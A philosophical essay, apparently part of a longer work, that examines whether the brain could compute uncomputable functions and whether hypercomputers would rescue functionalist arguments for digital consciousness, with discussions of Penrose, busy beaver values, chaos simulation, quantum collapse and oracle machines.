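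Penrose answered that such mistakes don't matter because mathematicians can find and correct them. He also gave a second version of the argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician, Ann, wonders whether she is F, meaning that F captures all her methods. She trusts her methods to prove only truths. So if she is F, then F proves only truths, and so does the larger system F′ formed by adding the statement "Ann is F". From the supposition that she is F, she therefore infers that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But if she is F, then F′ can prove everything she can infer from that supposition, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. She concludes that she is not F.

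David Chalmers replied that the problem is Ann's certainty about her own methods. He can be understood through the sentence "Ann can never establish this sentence". If she could establish it, it would be false, and her methods would have led her to a falsehood. Since she knows that they never do, she concludes that she can never establish the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has just established it. This contradiction arises whether or not Ann is a machine, so we can't blame it on supposing that she is one. Penrose responded that he needed mathematicians to be infallible only about a narrow class of statements, those of the form "this particular Turing machine never halts". But his argument still requires Ann to reason about whether she is F, and "Ann is F" is not a statement of that kind.

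In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He hoped for the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. Charlesworth (2016) reconstructs a similar conjecture and uses the phrase "perfectly consistent" to emphasise how strict a condition it places on the mind. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that we might be machines but unable to find out which. Timothy Carlson later proved that this is coherent. An idealised mathematician can be a Turing machine, know only truths, and know that she is a Turing machine, as long as she does not know which one.

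Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help a functionalist who wanted to replace the digital computer with a hypercomputer. Gödel's construction also works for a system if a machine with an oracle for the halting problem could print its theorems. The same five steps would then show that mathematicians surpass that machine too, and Penrose accepted that his reasoning also counts against oracle machines.

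### The busy beaver argument

Selmer Bringsjord, an American philosopher and computer scientist, has tried to replace the appeal to self-knowledge with something measurable. His example is a function, Σ(*n*), that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Among Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape of 0s and eventually halt, Σ(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that any machine leaves on its tape. A machine that leaves that many is called a "busy beaver", and people also use the name for the related function *S*(*n*), the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting.

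| States, *n* | Most 1s, Σ(*n*) | Most steps, *S*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 | 107 |
| 5 | 4,098 | 47,176,870 |

No Turing machine computes either function for every *n*, because one that did could solve the halting problem. Bringsjord and colleagues (2006), in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem*, nevertheless argue that people can. Their central premise is that if the human mind can compute Σ(*n*), it can eventually compute Σ(*n* + 1). Since people have computed Σ(1), it would follow that they could eventually compute any value. A Turing machine of limited complexity could not, so they conclude that people are not such machines. The idea goes back to Gödel's remark that a mind has finitely many possible states at each stage of its development, but that their number might grow towards infinity. Bringsjord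 and colleagues call their argument "formidable, not conclusive".

Nobody knew Σ(5) when Bringsjord's argument was published. Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, reported progress towards finding it and called this "a tiny step towards validating" the argument. Standard methods had left 1,676,482 five-state machines undecided, and his program proved that 1,468,620 of them never halt. It recorded the contents of the tape as a pair of whole numbers, looked for a pattern and then proved that the pattern continues. One machine, for example, keeps returning to the same state with two more 1s on its tape than before, so it never halts.

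An online collaboration finished this work in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that enumerates 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. General procedures for recognising endless runs dealt with almost all of them, and the collaborators wrote separate proofs for 13 difficult cases. Coq, a program that checks proofs line by line, verified the result.

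The premise passed this test, since people did get from four states to five. But their method gives no reason to think that they exceeded a Turing machine. An ordinary computer can check the whole proof, so a Turing machine that worked through all possible proofs in order of length would eventually have found it without human help. Similarly, the research mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 suggests that original proofs don't require a hypercomputer, but it cannot show that people have no abilities beyond those of such systems.

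The premise covers every *n*, and it already looks doubtful at six. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in coin tosses, it will almost certainly never halt. But no one had proved this when Blanchard and colleagues published their paper, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar sequence and has been open since the 1930s.

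For machines with enough states, the accepted axioms of mathematics no longer determine the values. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine with 745 states that halts only if standard set theory is inconsistent. If set theory is consistent, it therefore can't prove that this machine runs for ever, and it can't determine *S*(745). To continue, people would have to keep finding new axioms without end and know that they were true. A Turing machine could also determine ever higher values if somebody kept supplying it with the right axioms. The argument by Bringsjord and colleagues requires that people can find these axioms unaided, and having found five values of Σ is no evidence that they can.

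Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas give another argument in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), which starts from what we can imagine a person doing. Elsewhere, Bringsjord accepts that brains are no more powerful than Turing machines. He concludes that if persons hypercompute, they are not their brains and dualism is true, which few functionalists would welcome.

### An uncomputable wave

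Other writers have looked for uncomputability in the laws of physics. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an example in the wave equation, which describes how sound and light travel. A Turing machine can compute the starting state of their wave to any accuracy, but not its state a short time later.

A wave that spreads equally in all directions from a centre shows how this is possible. Suppose the wave is momentarily at rest and has height *f*(*r*) at distance *r* from the centre. It then travels one unit of distance per unit of time. The height at the centre at time *t* is

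*u*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) + *t* *f*′(*t*),

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The height at time 1 therefore depends on how steep the wave originally was at distance 1, as well as on how high it was. We can hide the halting problem in that slope.

1. Number the pairs of a Turing machine and an input. Let *a*ₙ be the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every *k* up to *n* for which pair number *k* halts within *n* steps. A Turing machine can compute each *a*ₙ. As *n* grows, these numbers approach a limit α, whose binary digits say which pairs halt.
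2. Choose *f* so that its height at distance 1 is zero and its slope at distances 1 − 1/2ⁿ and 1 + 1/2ⁿ is *a*ₙ, with the slope changing evenly in between. At distance 1 itself, the slope is α.
3. A Turing machine can compute *f* to any accuracy. The slope near distance 1 is never more than one, so the height within 1/2ⁿ of that distance is never more than 1/2ⁿ, and mistakes about the slope there hardly affect it.
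4. At time 1, the height at the centre is α, which no Turing machine can compute.

Nobody could use such a wave to solve the halting problem. An observer who read the height too early or too late by 1/2ⁿ would get roughly *a*ₙ, which a Turing machine could compute by running *n* machines for *n* steps each.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied to Pour-El and Richards in 2002 by proving that a Turing machine can compute how a wave develops if it is given the wave's initial heights and slopes to any desired accuracy. Including the slopes is reasonable for a physical wave because its energy depends on them. By this standard, the starting state in Pour-El and Richards's example is already uncomputable, and the equation only moves the uncomputable number from a slope to a height.

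The example also depends on an undamped wave that focuses on a point without losing any detail. Voltage spreads along a nerve fibre more like heat spreading along a metal bar, a process that smooths away sharp detail. Pour-El and Richards also proved that the heat equation never turns a computable starting state into an uncomputable later state.

### Chaos

Chaos is a more promising source of difficulty, because feedback and sensitivity to small disturbances are common in brains. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that minds depend on complex systems of this kind, and that nobody can model these systems mathematically well enough for a computer to emulate a mind. Their claim is mainly about what mathematicians can achieve. If they are right, nobody will ever write the program, but the brain might still follow computable laws.

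Highfield (2026) writes in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* that living things are full of chaotic processes, and that a digital simulation of chaos can in time become "a different creature altogether". If consciousness depends on the exact dynamics of an analogue brain, a digital computer may be unable to reproduce it. Highfield relies on work by his co-author Peter Coveney, a computational scientist. The Science Museum's *The problem with digital computers* quotes Coveney as saying that "computers can't simulate everything".

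The central experiment used a simple chaotic system, the generalised Bernoulli map, which repeatedly multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant β and keeps only the part after the decimal point. When β is 2, each step shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left and discards the first. Starting from 1/3, the exact sequence alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. But 1/3 has infinitely many binary digits, and a computer that uses a standard number format stores only some of them. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang point out in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems on Digital Computers* (2019) that with 23 stored digits, the computer runs out of digits after 23 steps and gives 0 from then on. With 52 digits, this happens a little later.

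For fractional values of β, the errors are harder to notice. Boghosian and colleagues calculated the averages that an endless simulation would give and found that they differed from the exact ones by up to 14 per cent when β was 4/3. They think no fixed number of digits would remove the problem, because a computer with finitely many numbers must eventually repeat itself. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) illustrates this with an eight-bit format, which has only 49 numbers from 0 to 1, so every sequence soon falls into a cycle. Coveney has also appealed to Sharkovskii's theorem, which concerns the cycle lengths that a continuous map must have. According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), he takes it to show that a finite set of numbers can't capture the full dynamics of a chaotic system.

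These findings seriously challenge the defence that a simulated brain could diverge from its original and still be organised the same way. If the averages are also wrong, the simulation might not even behave like a brain.

But a Turing machine isn't limited to a fixed number of digits. To find the result of 1,000 doublings to ten binary digits, it needs the first 1,010 binary digits of the starting number, which it can easily compute for 1/3. It could also store 1/3 as a fraction and get the exact sequence for ever. Extra digits also work for smoother chaotic systems. If each step multiplies an error by at most four, two extra binary digits of precision per step are enough to keep the error small. The required precision grows with the length of the run but is always finite.

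Any fixed level of precision fails if the run is long enough, but every finite run has some level of precision that suffices. Boghosian and colleagues fixed the precision and let the run go on forever, whereas a Turing machine simulating eighty years of a brain's activity can use as much precision as that run requires. Chaos makes prediction hard because people can't measure a brain's starting state to thousands of digits and because the calculation may be long, but neither problem makes the dynamics uncomputable.

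The long-term behaviour of some chaotic systems is uncomputable. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that simple dynamical systems can simulate any Turing machine, so no general method can predict whether one of them will ever reach a given region. But a Turing machine can still simulate such a system step by step, just as it can simulate another Turing machine. An uncomputable fact about an idealised brain's infinite future would therefore make no difference to a mind that lasts for eighty years.

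Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, measured how long simulations of four chaotic maps stay accurate by calculating every possible run in formats with up to 24 significant binary digits. One map was the logistic map, which replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). When they started from values with almost exactly the right statistics, an overall measure of error took 381 steps to reach 0.01 with 24 digits, 12 steps with 11 digits and 2 steps with 4 digits. In another test, starting from evenly spread values, the 24-digit simulation was most accurate after 95 steps, when its error was about two hundred times smaller than it would have been after running forever.

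Adding digits did not always reduce the error of an endless run, which was larger with 24 digits than with 23. But Ah-Weng and Coveney also derive an upper limit on the error after a given number of steps, for maps without sudden jumps. The limit combines how far the true system has yet to settle down, the rounding of the starting values, and the rounding at each step. For a run of fixed length, extra digits shrink both rounding terms towards zero. Ah-Weng and Coveney recommend many short runs instead of one long one, and note that reduced-precision simulations have worked well for weather and climate.

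It's also unclear how far the results apply to brains. The maps have one variable and no noise. *When Chaos Meets Computers*, an earlier study of similar failures in two maps, warns that they do not directly carry over to most chaotic systems. Brains have enormous numbers of variables, which makes short cycles less likely. They are also noisy, so the distant digits of a neuron's voltage never control its behaviour for long. Noise also removes the advantage of neural networks with infinitely precise weights. A programmer can add random noise of a realistic size to a simulation. Ah-Weng and Coveney did something similar by having the computer round up or down at random. For one of their maps, this made the final error about 165 times smaller with 24 digits, but larger with 11 digits. The results are a reason to check the precision of brain simulations, but they don't imply that those simulations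 need a machine more powerful than a Turing machine.

### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose's own proposal does call for one. Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't be enough, since a Turing machine can compute its predictions. Penrose therefore looked to a part of physics that nobody understands well, the apparent collapse of a quantum system from a combination of possible states into a single one. He proposes that gravity causes the collapse, after an average time of about

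τ ≈ ħ/*E*,

where *E* is a measure of the gravitational difference between the possible states. The greater the difference, the sooner the collapse. He also suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that give neurons their shape and carry materials around inside them. In the theory they published together in the 1990s, biological processes "orchestrate" quantum states across many microtubules, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness.

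Max Tegmark objected in 2000 that the quantum states could not last long enough. Contact with the surroundings destroys a combination of quantum states, a process called decoherence. Tegmark calculated that in the brain this would take 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for neurons that are both firing and not firing. The brain processes that seem relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long.

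Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different arrangement from the one in the theory. They calculated a time of between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, and argued that ordered water and other protection around the microtubules might extend this to the time the theory needs. In 2009 Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues concluded that the proposed changes in the microtubules' proteins were not biologically feasible.

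More recent experiments have not settled the dispute. In 2020 a team under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for the faint radiation that a simple version of gravitational collapse predicts. They didn't find it and ruled that version out, but Penrose doesn't think that collapse must produce radiation. In 2024 researchers gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This is some evidence that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but the drug also affects a neuron's ordinary chemistry and transport, so the result is not evidence of long-lasting quantum states.

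The first premise would be in doubt only if quantum states lasted long enough in the brain, gravity made them collapse, the outcomes followed an uncomputable pattern, and that pattern mattered to the mind. Almost all the published disputes are about the first two conditions. Penrose believes in an uncomputable pattern because of his argument from Gödel's theorem, so anyone who rejects that argument has little reason to think the outcomes are anything but random, and random outcomes wouldn't require a hypercomputer.

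### "Non-Turing" brains that compute nothing uncomputable

Several recent critics of digital consciousness also say the brain is not a Turing machine, but they mean that it works differently, not that it can compute things a Turing machine cannot. Campero and colleagues list fourteen objections to digital consciousness and separate "beyond Turing computability" from objections about analogue processing or physical time, which concern how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs.

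The most formal of these arguments uses an idea from Geoffrey Hinton, who pointed out in 2022 that a network could learn to exploit the quirks of one piece of hardware. What it learned would be useless on any other, so he called the computation "mortal". Ordinary software is "immortal" because it runs on any suitable machine. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that computational functionalists have to regard consciousness as a mortal computation.

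1. According to computational functionalism, there is a computation that every system capable of a certain experience, such as pain, can carry out.
2. Some animal is capable of that experience, but nobody could program it, because it cannot perform the basic instructions from which programs are built.
3. Any system that carries out a program's computation must be able to perform those basic instructions.
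4. The computation in question is therefore not a program.
5. Programs can express every Turing computation, so it is not a Turing computation either.

A mechanical adding machine raises a problem for the third step. It adds, and people write programs that add, but nobody can program the adding machine. By the same reasoning, adding would not be a Turing computation. Kleiner could reply that the gears and the program carry out different computations with the same results. But his conclusion would then depend on a very strict notion of what counts as the same computation, and a functionalist could adopt a looser one.

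Kleiner does not claim that the brain computes an uncomputable function. He distinguishes whether a computation is a Turing computation from whether a Turing machine can compute the same function by other means. He also allows that an ordinary program might realise a mortal computation. If it can't, the functionalist needs a machine whose learning is bound to its hardware, but that machine could work without an oracle or an infinite series of steps.

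Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their view biological computationalism. In a SciTechDaily article about their December 2025 paper, they attribute three features to computation in the brain. It combines discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuous processes, such as changes in voltage and chemical concentration. One cannot separate the algorithm from the machinery at any level, because ion channels, cells and circuits all affect one another. And the brain's limited energy supply shapes what it computes. They conclude that consciousness may require "new kinds of physical machines", though not necessarily living ones.

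A functionalist can accept much of this, because Milinkovic and Aru describe an organisation that they allow other materials might have. They doubt that a digital simulation has it, which challenges the premise that carrying out the computation preserves functional organisation. An analogue or hybrid chip might meet their demands even if a Turing machine could compute its behaviour to any accuracy. The same is true of an MIT team's theory, which Highfield mentions, that thought depends on analogue computation by interfering brain waves.

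The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects more of functionalism. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He also stresses that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, whereas a brain has to keep up with physical time. In October 2026, Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published a shorter case, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*. They hold that the evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone is not enough for experience.

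If consciousness depends on being alive, a hypercomputer would be no better a candidate than a laptop, because solving the halting problem would not give a machine a metabolism or a body to maintain. Chandaria, Seth and colleagues interpret the view that material matters as a limit on what can realise a given organisation. Such a limit might exclude silicon even if every process in a living brain is Turing-computable.

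### What would count as evidence

Rapaport thinks that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. A person's success at solving mathematical problems couldn't prove it by itself, because some Turing machine could produce the same finite record of answers. A stronger case would start with a process in the brain that existing computable models get wrong. Since those models might only be too simple, the case would also need a well-tested physical theory on which the process follows an uncomputable law. According to Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz, the logician Georg Kreisel considered it an open question whether any natural phenomenon leads to an uncomputable number. If Bekenstein's bound on the information a physical system can hold is correct, the uncomputable element would have to be in the probabilities of the brain's changes of state or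 in its inputs.

The process would also have to matter to the mind. Experimenters could try replacing it with a computable imitation, or with random noise that had the same average effects, and see whether perception, memory or reports of experience changed. If nothing changed, the functionalist could leave the process out of the simulation even if it was uncomputable.

Computable models have so far done well where scientists could test them in detail. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how ions crossing the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre produce an impulse. Huxley solved their equations numerically on a hand-cranked calculator, and the calculated impulse was close in shape and speed to those they had measured. Their model described one cell, and nobody has a comparable model of a human brain. But biologists have since added many other kinds of ion channel to the equations,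 and none has required an uncomputable term.

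## What a hypercomputer would have to be to support the functionalist

If something in the brain were beyond Turing machines, the usual argument for conscious digital computers would fail, but the mind could still be a machine. Copeland uses "wide mechanism" for the view that the mind may be any kind of machine, including one that computes functions no Turing machine can. Narrow mechanism holds that the mind is a machine no more powerful than a Turing machine.

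The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird wrote in 1987 that science had only three options: the brain is a computer equivalent to some Turing machine; the brain isn't a computer, but a Turing machine could simulate it perfectly, as people suppose is true of hurricanes; or no computer could simulate everything the brain does. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, adds two more. The brain might be an oracle machine, or an oracle machine might be able to simulate it even though it isn't a computer.

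An oracle machine has a finite program and works on discrete symbols one step at a time. Copeland concludes that functionalism would be vindicated if the brain were an oracle machine, because the description of such a machine, like that of a Turing machine, does not specify the hardware. But Fitz (2025) writes in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* that hypercomputing minds would make non-computational theories necessary. They disagree mainly about whether consulting an oracle counts as computing, and a functionalist who cares about organisation does not have to settle that question.

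A machine with uncomputable powers could be very simple. Copeland describes a device that stores numbers as electric charges, assuming that a charge can have any size. It receives two charges, reverses the sign of one, adds them, and prints 1 if the sum is zero and 0 otherwise. It can therefore determine whether any two computable numbers are exactly equal, which no Turing machine can do for every pair. A Turing machine would receive the numbers as programs that print their digits, and it could compare them with ever greater precision. It would eventually find any difference, but if the numbers were equal it would run forever.

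Nobody could build the device, because real charges come in whole multiples of a smallest unit. But it is still a counterexample to Dennett's argument that the simplest parts of a mind must fall under the Church–Turing thesis because they need no intelligence. The device would need no intelligence to add two charges, yet it would do something no Turing machine can.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's best-known argument against thinking computers is about a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, copies out strings of symbols and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

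Searle's argument depends on a man who can carry out every step by hand. Copeland points out that nobody could do this for an oracle machine. If a person with pencil and paper could work out the oracle's answers, then by the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine could compute them too. The same problem affects a later version of the argument, in which a gymnasium full of people acts out a neural network. Copeland adds that an oracle machine's program is just as formal as any other, so Searle needs a different argument to show that formal rules can never produce a mind.

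Searle could put the oracle in the room. The man would write a number on a slip of paper, post it into a sealed box and read off a 0 or a 1, and he would still understand no Chinese. But the man would be only one part of the machine, and many defenders of AI say that the understanding belongs to the whole room. Searle replied to them that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, but the man couldn't memorise the oracle.

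Copeland's reply is weaker for conversations of limited length. In an hour, the program can make only finitely many different queries to its oracle, whatever the people outside write. Somebody who knew the answers could print them in the rule book, and the man could then hold the conversation by hand. Copeland could say that the man is now following a different program, with a list in place of the oracle, but that works only if the mind depends on whether the answers come from a list or an oracle.

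### Penrose and the orders of oracle machines

Copeland also uses oracle machines against Penrose, whose argument from Gödel's theorem applies to them as well as to Turing machines. The argument excludes machines with an oracle for the halting problem, then machines with an oracle for those machines' own halting problem, and so on without end. Penrose called this "rather alarming" and suggested that human insight might be "just different" from oracle machines rather than as powerful as any of them.

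Copeland tries to give this suggestion a clear meaning. Some problems are too hard for any Turing machine but easier than the halting problem, in that an oracle for them would not let a machine solve the halting problem. Penrose's reasoning also excludes the possibility that mathematical insight is exactly as powerful as one of these intermediate oracles. No machine with such an oracle can solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle, so the argument from Gödel's theorem applies to them just as it applies to Turing machines. Copeland chose the oracle arbitrarily, so it isn't clear what sound procedure mathematicians could be using, and an argument that excludes so much probably has a false premise.

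### Five conditions

Copeland allows for a functionalist who believes in hypercomputers, but many hypercomputers would not support the functionalist's argument. A machine would have to meet five conditions to replace the digital computer in the standard argument.

1. No Turing machine can reproduce the organisation on which the mind depends.
2. The hypercomputer has the particular uncomputable power that this organisation requires.
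3. It shares the brain's inner organisation as well as giving the same outputs.
4. Physical causes and effects inside it carry out that organisation, including what it would do on other inputs.
5. Its material differs from a brain's in some relevant way.

If the brain's organisation were computable, the functionalist would need only an ordinary computer. A machine without the right power, inner organisation or causal structure would not be organised like a brain, so functionalism would give no reason to think it conscious. A machine made of the same material as a brain would show only that this material can support a mind.

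### Where an organisation could be uncomputable

There is little evidence that brains do anything uncomputable, but we can still ask what an uncomputable organisation would be like. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defines functional organisation precisely, by specifying a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and rules for how each component's state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The rules also determine how outputs depend on those previous states. The definition leaves out what the components are.

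If an organisation has finitely many components, each with finitely many states, and finitely many possible inputs at each step, its rules fit into a finite table that a Turing machine can follow, so the organisation is computable. An uncomputable organisation therefore needs a component with infinitely many possible states, an endless supply of new components, or transitions whose probabilities are uncomputable numbers. The infinite-precision neural networks have components with infinitely many possible states.

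The uncomputable element must also belong to the organisation that matters. Chalmers considers the level of detail fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and he thinks that in brains this is probably the level of neurons. If the thirtieth decimal place of a neuron's voltage never affects whether the neuron fires, that digit is not part of the organisation at that level, even if no Turing machine could compute it. Chandaria and colleagues treat the right level of detail as the main question dividing theories of consciousness. A functionalist who wants an uncomputable organisation has a reason to choose a very fine level, but the finer the level, the fewer materials can share the organisation.

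The machine's power must also match, but even an oracle strong enough to supply the right answers might do so by a different method. For example, a machine with a halting oracle can determine whether two computable numbers are equal. It writes a program that compares them ever more closely and stops at the first difference, then queries the oracle to find out whether that program ever halts. Copeland's charge device computes the same function just by adding two charges.

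### The infinite lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for an intelligent speaker without doing anything intelligent. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. The list would be impossibly long, since there are about 10¹⁴³¹ 1,000-character strings of letters and spaces, although most are nonsense. But it would be finite, so in principle a Turing machine could use it.

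An infinite lookup table extends Block's example to conversations of every length and to every other kind of input. For each finite history of inputs, it stores what a particular person would do next. If that person's behaviour followed an uncomputable function, the table would still be right every time, so it would be a hypercomputer with exactly the power required. It would also have the right responses stored for inputs it never received.

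The table lacks the organisation that produces a person's responses, and it has no states that play the role of a memory, a mood or a pain. When a person hears bad news, a single change of mood affects thousands of things they might say later. In the table, each of those responses is a separate entry. Changing one entry would leave the others as they were, whereas damage to a person's memory of a friend would alter many responses at once.

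A functionalist who thinks consciousness depends only on the function from inputs to outputs has to accept that the table is conscious. Most recent functionalists also care about how a system gets from one to the other, so they can reject that conclusion. But they must apply the same standard to every other hypercomputer. An accelerating Turing machine or a computer orbiting a black hole might compute whatever a brain computes and still be organised quite differently.

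### An unexplained oracle

An oracle machine could share more of the brain's organisation. Suppose neuroscientists found that the brain works like an ordinary network, except that one kind of component solves uncomputable problems. A machine with the same network, and an oracle in place of each such component, would match the brain at that level of detail.

But calling a component an "oracle" specifies only what answers it gives, not how it produces them. It might contain an infinite lookup table, an electric charge whose value has infinitely many digits that encode the answers, or a godlike mathematician who thinks about each question. In the last case the machine would include a conscious mind, though not because of its program. If the way the component produces its answers matters to the brain's experience, a description that includes an oracle omits part of the relevant organisation.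 If it doesn't matter, the functionalist has to explain why the description can stop at that level of detail, which seems an odd place to stop when no known mechanism can do what the component does.

Turing also left the mechanisms of his ordinary machines unspecified, but engineers have since performed their basic operations with relays, valves and transistors, which shows that very different materials can do the job. No known material can do what an oracle does.

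### Labels and causes

Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, defends a narrower version of Putnam and Searle's claim that almost any object implements any computation. If a robot's inputs are known in advance, its program runs through one unbranching series of states. A cup of tea also passes through a long series of different states, so one can pair its states with the robot's. Bishop argues that if running the program makes the robot happy, the tea is happy too. Since he thinks this is absurd, he rejects the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness.

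Hypercomputers make the problem more obvious. Suppose we number the pairs of a Turing machine and an input, then label the *n*th tick of a clock that never stops "yes" if the machine in the *n*th pair halts on its input and "no" if it doesn't. The clock now displays the halting function, but all the uncomputable information is in the labels, which nobody could apply without already knowing the answers.

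Piccinini's usability test would rule out the clock, but it is stricter than a functionalist needs. A better objection is that the labels make no difference to the clock, since its next tick comes in the same way whether the label is "yes" or "no". In an oracle machine, the answers 0 and 1 lead to different states and then to different behaviour. To support the functionalist, a hypercomputer must have uncomputable answers that affect its states and behaviour in this way.

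Counting every physical process as a computation would also be a mistake. A falling stone would then compute its own path, and if the laws of nature were uncomputable, the stone might be a hypercomputer. Brains would hypercompute too, but only because they are physical. And the claim that a mind depends on what a brain computes would mean only that it depends on what the brain physically does, which even people who think consciousness requires living tissue could accept.

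### Different materials

Suppose Penrose were right that conscious thought depends on gravity causing quantum states to collapse in an uncomputable way. An engineer might build a device that used the same kind of collapse in an artificial protein. Even if the device were conscious, it would give the functionalist only a little substrate independence. It would show that a mind doesn't need the brain's exact proteins, but we would still have no reason to think a mind could do without that kind of physics.

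A stronger case would need a quite different process that followed the same uncomputable pattern. Such a process is much harder to find than another realisation of a computable one, because a general-purpose computer can imitate every computable process. Nothing in known physics can imitate every uncomputable process, and no single oracle could either.

Uncomputable neurons would also rule out many of the odd realisations in the philosophical literature. Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, with people in place of neurons, and Searle imagined the same with water pipes. If some neurons followed an uncomputable function, a citizen with a rule book could not replace one of them, for the same reason that the man in the Chinese room could not act as an oracle.

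None of this contradicts Chalmers's principle that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if the actual laws of nature allow only systems made of neurons, glia and the like to be conscious. Those laws might allow nothing else to have the required organisation. According to Campero and colleagues, Rosa Cao argues that what neurons do depends closely on what they are made of, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously even if neurons' behaviour is computable. A replacement neuron would have to respond to many chemicals, in ways that depend on where they act on it and on its history, and keep changing its connections.

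So Copeland's claim that the description of an oracle machine leaves the hardware open doesn't imply that different kinds of hardware could fit that description. A merely stipulated oracle gives the functionalist at most the weakest form of substrate independence, metaphysical possibility. To establish possibility under the actual laws of nature, the functionalist would need an actual process.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

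To argue for his principle, Chalmers first assumes the opposite, that a silicon robot with a person's exact organisation would have no experiences. He then imagines replacing the person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip receives the signals that the neuron would have received, computes a response and sends the signals that the neuron would have sent. The person's organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout. By the end the person is a copy of the robot, so on this assumption the person's experiences must disappear somewhere along the way.

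If the experiences disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps. The alternative is that they fade gradually. Chalmers imagines someone halfway through the process, called Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only pale pink and murky brown. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon robot is probably conscious, though he doesn't claim that fading is logically impossible.

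In a second thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon circuit next to the part of the brain it duplicates, with a switch between them. If silicon gave a person blue experiences where neurons gave red ones, flipping the switch would make the person's experience "dance" between red and blue. The person would notice nothing, because the organisation would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, replies that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss such a change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals.

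Both thought experiments assume that a chip can do what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron has 100 chances to fire each second, and fires at the *n*th chance if the *n*th binary digit of some uncomputable number is 1. No program prints all those digits, so any chip that relies on a program will sooner or later fail to match the neuron. A chip with an oracle that supplies the digits would always match it. The functionalist therefore seems to need a hypercomputer to complete the replacement.

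But in an eighty-year life, the neuron has only about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chances to fire. Recording whether it fired each time takes one bit per chance, or about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. A chip that read this record would fire exactly when the neuron would have fired. Every other neuron would receive the same signals, and the person would say and do the same things. If Joe's mistakes are too implausible to believe when ordinary chips replace his neurons, they are just as implausible when one of those chips reads from a memory card.

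If all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons were like this, the lists would take about 2.7 × 10²¹ bytes. That is more than a skull could hold, but any Turing machine could store them because its tape is unlimited.

### What the stored record leaves out

This neuron ignores its inputs, so the list would be right whatever happened to the person. It would fail only if the person lived into an eighty-first year, when the neuron would keep firing but the chip would have nothing left to read. Nobody could write the list in advance without knowing the number's digits, though somebody could record it from the neuron and use it in a rerun.

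A neuron that responds to its surroundings is a more serious test. Suppose a neuron has 40 input lines, each on or off. The pattern on the lines can describe any Turing machine with four states and two symbols, because such a machine's table has eight entries and each fits in five bits: one for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move and three for the next state or the command to halt. The neuron fires if that machine would eventually halt when started on a blank tape.

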